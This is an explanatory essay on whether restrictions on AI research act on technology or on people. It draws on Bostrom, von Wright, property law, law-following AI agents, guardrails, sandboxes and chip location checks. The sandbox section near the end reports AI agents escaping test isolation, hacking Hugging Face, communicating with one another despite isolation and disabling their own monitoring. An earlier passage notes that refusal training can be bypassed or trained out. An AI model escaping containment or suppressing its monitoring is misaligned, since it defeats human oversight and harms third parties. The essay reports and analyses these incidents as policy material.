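# Does restricting AI research act on technology or on people?

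## What does it mean to act on a technology rather than on people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for work such as writing, planning and scientific reasoning. The most capable systems today are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data with a great deal of computing power, or compute. These models could do serious harm, through misuse or behaviour that no developer intended, so many proposals would restrict them. Legislators write the restrictions, agencies and companies carry them out, and researchers and users lose options because of them, although supporters often describe the restrictions as falling on the technology and leaving people alone.

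Several kinds of measure recur in the debate. A research moratorium is a temporary or conditional halt to a defined kind of research. For example, a government might order laboratories not to train any model above a certain size for a year. A deployment restriction limits the release of a model, or who may use it and for what. A company might release a finished model only to hospitals it has vetted. A guardrail is a limit that engineers build into a model or the software around it so that some requests fail or get a different answer, as when a chatbot refuses to give a recipe for nerve gas.

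"Sandbox" has two easily confused meanings. A technical sandbox is a computing environment that should keep a program from affecting anything outside it, such as a machine with no network connection on which engineers try out new software. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms test products, sometimes under relaxed rules. For example, a medical regulator might let a few firms try diagnostic software on consenting patients for six months. A regulatory sandbox does not confine the program, and it may give firms more freedom than they had before.

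The word "ban" can cover more than one of these measures. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, use it for both temporary moratoria and permanent prohibitions, but they distinguish a ban on research from a ban on deployment.

### How two accounts classify a ban

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the possibility that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely by default. This default, which he calls the semi-anarchic condition, has three features: states cannot reliably watch and intercept everyone, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise such a world: restrict technological development, change the distribution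 of motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

On this list, restricting technology is separate from everything one might do to people, but the separation seems to come from the logical form of the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, devastation follows if development continues and the three features of the semi-anarchic condition persist, and each remedy removes one of those four conditions. The list therefore does not specify what anyone would have to do, or to whom, to stop development.

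Bostrom's proposals for restricting technology still depend on what people do. Stopping technological development completely would require something close to "a cessation of inventive activity everywhere in the world", which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom prefers to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy that amounts to advice for researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators. One piece of that advice is not to work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium.

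Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment makes this clearer. Suppose that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but it would have to close university departments and force out staff and students, and the secret would probably leak anyway. Or it might ban glass production, confiscate window panes and seize batteries. Although these measures target things, Bostrom expects that enforcing them would require severe penalties for possession, paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. Banning glass would therefore affect people in every household, many more than a research ban, which would fall mainly on physicists.

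In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne class a successful ban on AI research as cultural rather than technical. They ask how humanity might survive AI, and two of their answers are plateaus, in which AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us. In a technical plateau, barriers in the science itself stop progress. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. They imagine increasingly severe bans, first on systems more powerful than those already in use, then on machine learning altogether, and even on programming languages. They also treat limits on computer chips, including a ban on producing the most powerful ones, as ways to carry out such a ban. Chips are physical objects, but limits on them still count as cultural here because people choose to impose them.

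A ban on AI research belongs under "restrict technological development" for Bostrom and under culture for Cappelen and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, because Bostrom sorts by which condition of the disaster fails, while Cappelen and colleagues sort by why powerful AI fails to arrive. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that their own line blurs. Research needs money, talent and suitable norms, so "scientific progress is itself cultural", and if AI stalled for want of funding, one could call the result either kind of plateau. They leave such cases to the reader, since they want to estimate the overall chance of survival, and the label on a borderline case doesn't change that estimate. The label matters more to someone drafting a rule, because a shortage of funds and a legal prohibition may produce the same plateau, but different people cause them and different people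 can undo them.

### Three meanings of "technology"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "technology". Bostrom uses it in the broadest sense, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, write that technology is "knowledge as well as artifacts", and they stress how much of it grows out of ordinary work. Ships, for example, improved over long periods through small changes, often made by skilled craft workers without scientific training. Technology can therefore mean artefacts (chips, missiles, model files), knowledge (theories, methods, designs) or human practice (what people do when they build, test and use things).

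The German V-2 missile shows how the three are connected. After the Second World War, both the Americans and the Soviets modelled their own ballistic missiles on it. The Americans had German-built V-2s and most of the design team, while the Soviets painstakingly built replicas with help from some of the designers. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that the physical missile was valuable because nobody can reduce technological knowledge to a set of verbal rules. If a government had tried to stop the V-2 from spreading by destroying the missiles, the designers would still have known a good deal about making them, and if it had detained the designers instead, others could still have copied the missiles.

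If "technology" means artefacts, one can act on it in a straightforward sense, by physically changing an object such as a chip or a road. Somebody has to do the work, but the change remains after that person leaves.

Knowledge is harder to control than physical material. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that anyone can copy them. Joy wanted to limit dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which means restricting what researchers do. Joy acknowledged that verification would meet strong resistance over lost privacy and freedom of action, and that scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations even when doing so would hurt them personally. A hostile reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, placed Joy in a long line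 of theocrats and autocrats "attacking our pursuit of unlimited knowledge". The two sides disagree about whether the restriction is wise, but both describe it as a restriction on what people may try to find out.

If "technology" means practice, then restricting a technology is the same as restricting what people do, but because this is true by definition, it settles very little.

An AI model is a file of numbers on a disk. Producing it takes methods that researchers have worked out and practical skill in running the training. Deleting the file would leave the methods and the skill in place.

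### Five roles

Asking five narrower questions is more useful than asking what a measure "acts on." The questions below are a working analysis, not an established theory. Speed limits and speed bumps are a convenient test for them because towns use both for the same purpose.

| Role | Meaning | Speed limit | Speed bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The person or body that a rule tells what to do | Drivers | The road crew that has to build it |
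| Trigger | The fact that brings a rule into force | Driving on the signed stretch of road | A condition for building one, such as a school on the street |
| Point of change | What is physically or behaviourally different once the measure works | How people drive | The road surface and, through it, how people drive |
| Burden-bearer | Whoever loses an option, money or time | Drivers and passengers | Drivers and passengers, ambulance crews among them |
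| Aim | The outcome for whose sake someone takes the measure | Fewer deaths and injuries | Fewer deaths and injuries |

A speed bump changes the road, burdens drivers, and involves a legal duty that falls on the road crew. People who say it acts on any one of these are right, and they can agree once each names the role they mean. The bump burdens drivers in almost the same way as a speed limit, but a legislature can exempt ambulances from the limit, whereas an ambulance still has to slow down for the bump.

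The line between acting on a technology and acting on people is not always clear. A speed bump changes the road, but it slows traffic largely because drivers choose to avoid the jolt, and a driver who doesn't mind the jolt can drive over it fast. A device that capped the car's speed would leave the driver no such choice. Regulation by design, which makes the unwanted act impossible, therefore needs separate treatment.

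In rules about AI, the trigger is the role that people most easily mistake for another. The addressee of a rule for models above a certain size is the company that trains them, but because a fact about the model triggers the rule, people can wrongly conclude that the rule applies to the model.

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1966) gave what is probably the best practical reason to care whether a change is made to technology or to people. Solving a social problem usually requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, while solving a technological one takes far fewer individual decisions. Weinberg borrowed the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's example of a safer car, which, once the industry adopts it, will cut traffic deaths faster and more surely than a campaign for careful driving. Weinberg called such a remedy a technological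 fix, and conceded to critics that putting one into effect itself "requires a positive social action". This concession does little to weaken the argument, because although somebody's conduct has to change in either case, it is much easier to deal with a few carmakers than with every motorist in the country.

### What depends on the answer

One view is that all governance acts on people, because only people and organisations can obey or break a rule. Another is that some measures act on the technology itself, because an altered chip or model works differently whatever its users intend. A third is that the two cannot be separated, because a technology consists partly of what people know and do, and changing its design changes what they can do.

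Older arguments about artefacts include counterparts to both views. Brey (2005) contrasts two accounts of the contraceptive pill. In one, the pill itself helped to bring about sexual liberation. In the other, people already in a revolution gave the pill its role, and it had no such power itself. MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the idea that technology develops outside society and then affects it, but they take seriously Langdon Winner's claim that designs can open some social options and close others. Winner's examples were roads that favoured some kinds of traveller over others and a plutonium-based energy supply that would encourage state surveillance. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that the plutonium prediction had not come true.

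Unlike other technologies, AI may require a third category besides "technology" and "people". *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, so it classes a superintelligent machine as an agent and not a tool. A limit on such a machine would restrict an agent that is not a person.

The choice between the views matters because a rule can limit the options of people it does not bind. Bostrom suggests that, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, a country could have a small number of closely monitored firms provide synthesis as a service. The rule could bind only manufacturers and providers. A biologist who wanted a machine in the laboratory would have no duty under it but would still lose the option of buying one. Counting only the people the rule binds would leave out the biologist, whose freedom it also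 limits.

How a measure fails also depends on what it changes. Measures that rely on people's motives are weak where a few exceptions are enough to cause disaster. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from an easily made weapon by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people a given weapon would require, so Bostrom spreads the guess evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six.

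Good motives don't prevent accidents either. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one person presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Torres uses this calculation to argue that scholars should study agents as well as weapons, but it supports having fewer buttons at least as well.

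Measures that act on things rather than people fail in other ways. In "easy nukes", people hide batteries before the authorities can collect them, and broken glass stays scattered across the landscape for years. Weinberg thought that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. A deployment restriction can keep every model off the market while the models keep improving. Sterri and Skjelbred expect investors to fund research during such a ban and work to overturn it, so that much more capable systems would reach the public all at once when it ended.

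## Can a rule be addressed to a technology?

The main argument for the view that all governance acts on people is that a rule works only on someone who can understand it and change their behavior in response. A legislator who wants less of something usually sets a standard and a penalty for violating it. A chip cannot understand the standard or respond to the penalty, so on this argument every rule about chips is a rule for the people who make, sell or use them.

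### What an addressee must be able to do

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described law as a way of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, William Lucy (2024) argues from this description that lawmakers must assume the people they address can understand a rule, control their own conduct and deliberate. People need to deliberate because they get from understanding a rule to acting on it by reasoning. Lucy could command the trees in the garden to drop their leaves on 14 October every year, but the command would be silly, since trees can neither understand it nor decide when their leaves fall.

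Fuller's eight requirements for the rule of law follow from the same idea. Lawmakers must publish their rules, make them reasonably clear and general, keep them fairly constant and not apply them to the past. The rules must not contradict one another or require the impossible (Lucy's example is an order to hover unaided above the ground for eight hours a day), and officials must enforce them as they stand. These requirements help people who are trying to comply, but would make no difference to something that cannot try, such as a tree.

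Lucy does not limit these capacities to humans. Many animals seem to notice their surroundings, learn from them and act on what they learn, so the ability to deliberate may extend beyond humans. A machine with all three capacities would therefore pass the test.

The argument also applies only to rules. Lucy contrasts law with regulation by design, which the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management. A one-way barrier, for example, works even on people who have never heard of it. Lucy worries that more regulation of this kind will reduce human agency. But it also shows that the example of the trees proves little, since a gardener can prune trees even though they cannot have duties.

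### A cap on training runs, taken apart

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a more exact way to find out whom a rule addresses. Its chapter *The Analysis of Norms* distinguishes six components of a prescription, which is a command, permission or prohibition that somebody gives to somebody. A good test is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a cap from a draft international treaty on AI. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the cap limits it to a total of a trillion trillion arithmetic operations (FLOP). The table shows how the ban might look as a national law.

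| Component | Meaning | In the training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Whether something ought to, may or must not happen | Must not |
| Content | The act or activity in question | Carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations |
| Condition of application | What must be true for there to be an opportunity to do it, and any further condition in the rule | Access to enough chips, electricity and data for such a run |
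| Authority | Whoever issues the prescription | The legislature |
| Subject | Whoever has to comply | People and companies in the country |
| Occasion | When or where the prescription applies | Any time while the law is in force |

Von Wright uses "subject" to mean the addressee of a rule. Technology appears in the rule's content and condition of application but not as its subject, and rewording the rule would not change that. Complying with "Models above 10²⁴ FLOP are prohibited" still means that somebody refrains from training such a model. Von Wright made a similar point about "Smoking prohibited", which orders smokers to put out their cigarettes and forbids everyone else to light one. Likewise, the training cap orders a company with a run in progress to stop before the count passes 10²⁴ and forbids others to start a run that would pass it.

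In this version the number belongs to the content, because it helps describe the forbidden act. A drafter could instead write that if a run reaches 10²⁴ operations, its operator must shut it down. Von Wright would call this a hypothetical norm, like an order to shut a window if it starts raining. The number is now a further condition, and reaching it triggers the rule. The operator is the subject of both versions.

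A treaty adds another layer because it binds governments, requiring each to forbid large training runs at home. Each government is therefore the subject of the treaty's prescription and the authority behind the domestic one. Von Wright discussed only individuals and left open whether a state or a company is a subject in its own right or shorthand for its members.

In a later chapter, *Norms and Existence*, von Wright sets out conditions for a command to exist. The subject must be able to do the kind of thing commanded. The authority must make the command known and back it with a threat of punishment that the subject takes seriously. Von Wright imagines an officer who orders a soldier to swim across a river when the soldier cannot swim. The soldier cannot disobey, because disobeying requires the ability to obey, so the officer has only tried to give a command.

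On this account, the training cap has far fewer subjects than its wording suggests. Most people could not carry out a run of that size, so they can neither obey the cap nor break it. Chips can perform the operations, but a threat cannot motivate them to stop.

### Rights against the whole world

Lawyers argued about a similar question long before computers. A right is *in personam* if it holds against particular people, as when someone has made you a promise, and *in rem* (roughly, "against a thing") if it holds against everyone. The usual example of a right in rem is a landowner's right that others keep out. Courts also hear proceedings in rem, which settle the legal position of a thing such as a piece of land or a ship. The term *in rem* suggests that the law sometimes deals directly with things.

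Oliver Wendell Holmes (1900), in *William B. Tyler vs. Judges of the Court of Registration*, rejected the idea that a legal proceeding can be against a thing rather than people. Massachusetts had created a court that could register a title to land by a decree binding on everybody, including people whose claims nobody had discovered. A man who claimed an interest in some land objected that such a decree could destroy people's rights without due process. Holmes, who was chief justice of the state's highest court, upheld the statute, but wrote that "All proceedings, like all rights, are really against persons," and that a proceeding in rem, which is nominally against a thing, simply affects more people.

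The decree affected people as well as land, so those people needed a warning. Most of the judges were willing to assume that the legislature still had to notify known claimants if it changed the form of the case from an action against persons to one against land. They upheld the statute because they thought it gave good enough notice: a letter to each known claimant, an announcement in a newspaper and a copy posted on the land.

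The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave the same view a more exact form. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers use "property" sometimes for a physical object and sometimes for the legal relations that concern it, and shift between the two meanings. The meanings of "technology" can be confused in the same way. In a later article, Hohfeld broke rights in rem into relations between pairs of people. X has a claim against Y that Y do something if and only if Y owes X a duty to do it. Suppose A owns a field called Blackacre and the only other people in the world are B, C and D. A then has three rights, one against each of them, and each of them has a separate duty to stay out. In a world of *n* people there would be *n* − 1 such pairs, none of which would include the field.

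Hohfeld separated the duties because B can trespass without C doing anything wrong, and A can invite B in while still keeping C out.

Several property theorists think that this analysis loses what is distinctive about property. *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie* (Gopal Sreenivasan, 2024) sets out an objection by James Penner, who argues that on Hohfeld's account a walker would have to know who A is, and that A owns Blackacre, to know about the duty to stay out, and would need the same knowledge about every other piece of property on the walk. Penner argues that the walker in fact needs to know only that one must not trespass on property that is not one's own, that people around here own fields like this one, and that this field belongs to somebody else. The thing defines the duty, whoever owns it. Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith also stress that people need much less information when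 the law defines their duties by things.

Sreenivasan wants to rescue Hohfeld but finds several weak points:

- Hohfeld identifies each legal relation by the two people in it, so A cannot strictly transfer any rights by selling Blackacre to Z. The sale has to extinguish A's rights and create nearly identical ones for Z.
- If B, C and D each made A the same promise on separate occasions, the resulting pairs would look exactly like a right in rem. Nothing in the structure tells the two apart.
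- A child born tomorrow will automatically come to have a duty to stay off Blackacre, and Hohfeld's pairs do not show this.

Sreenivasan doubts that Hohfeld's theory needs the walker to identify the owner. A person on a bridge doesn't need to know who is walking underneath to know not to throw an anvil over the side. But he grants Penner the point for the sake of argument and repairs the theory by adding a rule that if A has a property right against one person that they keep out, A has the same right against everyone else. The walker can then infer the duty from general knowledge, and the rule also covers the newborn child. This means giving up Hohfeld's principle that each relation is logically independent of the others. Sreenivasan thinks Hohfeld had already given it up, because he also recognised legal powers, such as the power to release someone from a promise, and using a power always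 changes some other relation.

Others think the two sides are compatible. In *Hohfeld and Property* (2018), a review for the online journal Jotwell, Michael Green endorses Christopher Newman's argument that things explain why property rights exist and have the content they do. Rules that people can apply by looking at an object, without investigating anyone's relationship with anyone else, are very useful. The resulting rights can still hold between individuals.

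This seems right, and it fits the training cap well. The cap's drafters define the duty by the size of a training run, so an engineer can work out what the cap forbids without knowing whom it protects. But the duty to stay out of the field still belongs to Penner's walker, and nobody in the property dispute thinks the field has a duty. The dispute is about how to define duties, and it gives little support to the idea that a technology could have them.

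### When the defendant is an object

Civil forfeiture is formally directed at property, but it affects the people who claim that property. In the United States, the government can take property that it connects with a crime by suing the property itself as the defendant. In *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006), a federal appeals court let the government keep cash that police had found in a motorist's rented car. The motorist and two other men who claimed shares of the cash lost the money.

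Holmes had already written of the older practice of suing ships that a ship "cannot do a wrong or make a contract". Saying that a ship has committed a wrong is shorthand for saying that it is treated as if it had, because some person did. Naming the ship as the defendant is a convenient fiction that misleads people when they start to believe it.

The fiction does affect who pays, though. A claim over a wrong by the ship's master can apply to every interest in the vessel, so an owner who did nothing wrong may lose it. The owner's other wealth is safe because the claim is against the ship alone. Because the court has power over the ship, its judgment can also bind people it could not find. An ordinary lawsuit against the master would have none of these effects.

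Forfeiture changes who holds an object, and sometimes takes it from people who broke no rule, but it doesn't give the object a duty. A court order to delete an AI model could work in much the same way. Whoever owned the model or relied on it would bear the loss, even if they had done nothing illegal.

### AI agents that can read the rule

Unlike fields and banknotes, AI agents can read a statute. These systems act on somebody's behalf through a computer, for example by navigating the internet, dealing with other parties online or writing software. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) accept that the law today aims all its commands at human beings, even when it regulates companies or protects animals. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which are entities that have legal duties and whose actions count in law as their own. In high-stakes settings such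 as government, the law would also require developers to design the agents to refuse illegal orders.

The proposal does not make AI agents legal persons. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the two need not go together. Children and people in comas have rights but fewer duties than competent adults, so an entity could also have duties and no rights. The troubling precedent for this is slavery, which they mention for completeness but firmly reject as a model. They base their case for giving AI agents duties on the agents' abilities. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

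AI agents do well on Lucy's three capacities. Current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, and with search tools they can keep up with changes. Much of the earlier legal scholarship assumed that engineers would have to translate each law into computer code, in which case only the engineers would need to understand it.

Von Wright's conditions are harder to meet, because they require a command to be backed by a credible threat of punishment. He held that a person who complies without such a threat may have good reasons but is not obeying a command. An agent that refuses illegal orders because of its training would be in that position. But *Norms and Existence* also grants that people do not normally comply out of fear. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses designing AI systems to take what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal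 point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for one's conduct and not merely trying to avoid sanctions. If that is enough for a law-abiding person, it is hard to see why an AI agent would need to be afraid. The lack of a threat matters more when an agent breaks the law and a court has to decide how to respond.

Courts could avoid giving AI agents duties by saying that an agent has "broken the law" whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the fictive approach. He grants that it requires no new legal category and is probably what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. His main objection is that agents may act in ways that no human could, for example by copying themselves, erasing their own memory or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Judges would then have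 to ask how the law would treat a human who did something impossible for humans. The approach also fails for any law that applies only to AI agents. Finally, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, so extending this doctrine to AI would require an agent with a duty to breach.

Another objection is that many crimes and some other legal wrongs require intention. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI agents, at least those of 2024, do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using AI. They propose that courts apply objective standards instead, and they regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as "the real parties in interest".

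O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely consist of a disposition to pursue a goal, which an AI agent could have without any inner experience. Courts already infer human intentions from outward evidence. With an AI agent, they could look at its instructions, training and the written reasoning it produces before it acts, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Legislators could also drop the mental element. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone's property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it can know that a statement is false. Gervais and Nay (2026) take a related approach in *The Phantom Agent*, where courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without giving the system any legal status.

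Intention is probably not the decisive problem. A more serious worry is that talk of an agent's duties could hide the people responsible for it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would also have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, and that a gap would remain if the agents themselves had no duties. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that someone who acts for another person must still obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who uses AI agents instead of employees and leaves them to run the company without oversight. Human employees would have had legal duties, but under current law the agents have none, even though their actions may be just as harmful.

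In this reply, most of the practical effect seems to come from the duty on developers and users. A court can fine a developer, who can then retrain the agent. The agent's own duty mainly sets the standard for judging whether the developer has done enough.

In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that non-human legal persons, among them corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have existed for two thousand years. All of them have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the question is enforcement. The same doubt applies to giving AI agents duties without personhood, since a duty does not help anyone find the person who started the agent.

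It is also unclear how much the proposal would add to ordinary liability. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants expected that existing doctrines, suitably adapted, would give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted this, partly because companies insure themselves, and insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in the similar field of cybersecurity. Government officials, however, are often immune from lawsuits, and few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. The case for AI agents that refuse illegal orders therefore looks strongest in government.

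The workshop also discussed how such agents would handle unclear or rarely enforced laws. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. An agent would also need a method of interpreting laws, such as following a statute's wording or looking to its purpose, and it would apply the same method on a very large scale. A developer would have to choose that method when designing the agent, so even a rule addressed to the agent would reach it through the developer's decisions.

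Still, a law-following agent would differ from everything else considered here, because a legislature could change its behaviour by amending a statute, without ordering anyone to alter the agent. Suppose the law caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and a laboratory tells such an agent to start a larger one. The agent could look up the cap and refuse. If the law gave the agent duties, it would be a subject of the cap in von Wright's sense, setting aside his requirement of a threat. The model the laboratory wanted to train would still be part of the cap's content.

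## Do guardrails and sandboxes act on the system itself?

Some measures work without anyone having to follow them, so the argument that only people, and perhaps some AI agents, can follow a rule does not cover them. A locked door, for example, stops even someone who is willing to trespass. If some restrictions on AI work like a lock, they act on the technology in a sense that a rule cannot.

### Making an act impossible

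In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) calls regulation by design "technological management". It covers designing products and places, and automating processes, to rule out certain actions or remove people from an activity altogether. Brownsword contrasts it with rules, which concern what people ought to do. In its hardest form, technological management determines only what people can and cannot do.

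Brownsword gives the example of the drone sighting that closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. Some people wanted better rules, and the government promised the police new powers and a three-mile no-fly zone around airports. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport, or at least bring intruders down. A no-fly zone depends on pilots knowing where it is and caring about it. If manufacturers instead wrote software that kept a drone's motors from starting within three miles of a runway, even a pilot who had never heard of the zone would stay out of it. The software changes the drone, so nobody has to persuade its owner to comply.

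Someone has to persuade the manufacturers, and the work continues after that. Lucy observes that technological management (such as fences, safes and vehicle immobilisers) is old and that people usually design it. Brownsword says regulators must also check whether a design produces the behaviour they wanted and fix it when it doesn't. Someone would have to update the drone software's map whenever an airport opened.

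Brownsword also classifies technological measures as soft or hard, and as internal or external to the agent they target. A speed bump is soft because a driver can still speed over it. Training an AI model to refuse changes the model internally, while filters and sandboxes sit outside it.

### How guardrails work

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to text. To train a model to refuse, developers collect requests it should turn down, along with examples or scores that show what a good response would be. They then adjust the weights so that refusals become more likely for requests of that kind, while useful answers stay likely for harmless ones. Afterwards, the tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that enable the model to translate a letter or write a program, rather than contained in a separate component.

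This is probably the best example of a measure that acts on the technology, because it changes the model itself. Every copy of the file includes it, and the model behaves differently whatever its users intend and whether or not they know about the change. It would still do so if the company that trained it closed.

The change is only a tendency, though, and some users find wordings that get past it. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals out, usually with far less computing power than the original training took. Only the company can do this if it keeps the weights on its own computers and lets users send requests over the internet, but if it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them can do it too.

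A filter is a program separate from the main model. One filter might score each request before it reaches the model, and another might score the answer before the user sees it. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the exchange or sends the request to a weaker model. The main model's weights don't change. People choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more misuse but also stops more students with ordinary questions about viruses.

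Tiered access doesn't have to change any part of the system. A company might check who applicants are and what they do, then give some customers the full model and the rest a limited one. Similarly, a pharmacist decides who gets a drug by checking for a prescription, without changing the tablets.

### One model under two names

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined these measures in November 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its announcement described them as the same underlying model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described an earlier pair that Anthropic released in June as identical apart from Fable's safeguards.

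Fable 5.2 is on general sale. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, filters automatically pass many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, and life scientists have a separate programme.

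Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and neither the filter nor the verification programme changes it. The filter responds to the request. If an unverified customer asks Fable for help with a tax spreadsheet, Fable answers, but if the same customer asks for help breaking into a server, the filter probably sends the request to Opus 4.8, a separate, less capable model. The verification programme sorts users. A verified security team can send the same request about the server to Mythos and get an answer from the full model.

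Whether Anthropic has restricted "the model" depends on what "model" means. Anthropic has limited the product that most people buy, meaning the weights and the software around them. It has not made the underlying model any less able to help with a cyberattack, so the verification programmes can offer that ability to people Anthropic trusts.

The filters affect some users much more than others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. A customer who works in finance may never notice the filters, but a biologist without verification will meet them often and has to apply to a company for permission to use the full system. After releasing the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic announced an update to its biology safeguards that it said substantially reduced false positives,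 harmless queries that a filter flags by mistake. Biologists could then use the model for more, although the law, their own conduct and, as far as the announcement indicates, the model itself had not changed.

### Technical sandboxes

To build a technical sandbox, engineers typically run a program on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files. They deny the program permission to access anything outside that machine and block all network connections except those on a short list. They can leave the program itself unchanged and alter only its surroundings, which fits Brownsword's inclusion of places as well as products.

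A completely sealed sandbox would be useless for testing, because testers have to put tasks in and get results out. They must therefore decide which openings to leave, and the system might escape through any of them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. It also reported researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

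California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company a public nuisance and asked a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the hack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

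No court has ruled on these allegations, but the choice of defendant is still informative. A working sandbox contains a system without the need to give anyone an order. When this one failed, the state needed a defendant that could pay and could change its practices, so it sued the company that had built and run the test.

Another weakness is that a capable AI agent may be able to remove the safeguards meant to confine it. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In most technological management, only people can remove a safeguard, such as its owners, its engineers or perhaps intruders.

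### Chips that report where they are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. Location verification would help officials notice such diversions. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains a version that uses "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a signal to a chip, the chip returns a reply cryptographically tied to it, and the server measures the delay.

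Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone to the chip and back in that time, so the chip is at most 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away.

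The check can clear a chip but cannot prove that someone has smuggled it. A slow reply might mean that the chip is in Shenzhen, but it might also mean that the network is congested, and a chip that sends no reply may be switched off. This is probably why CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says such a system would generate leads and calls for physical inspections to follow them up. The report describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and says the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

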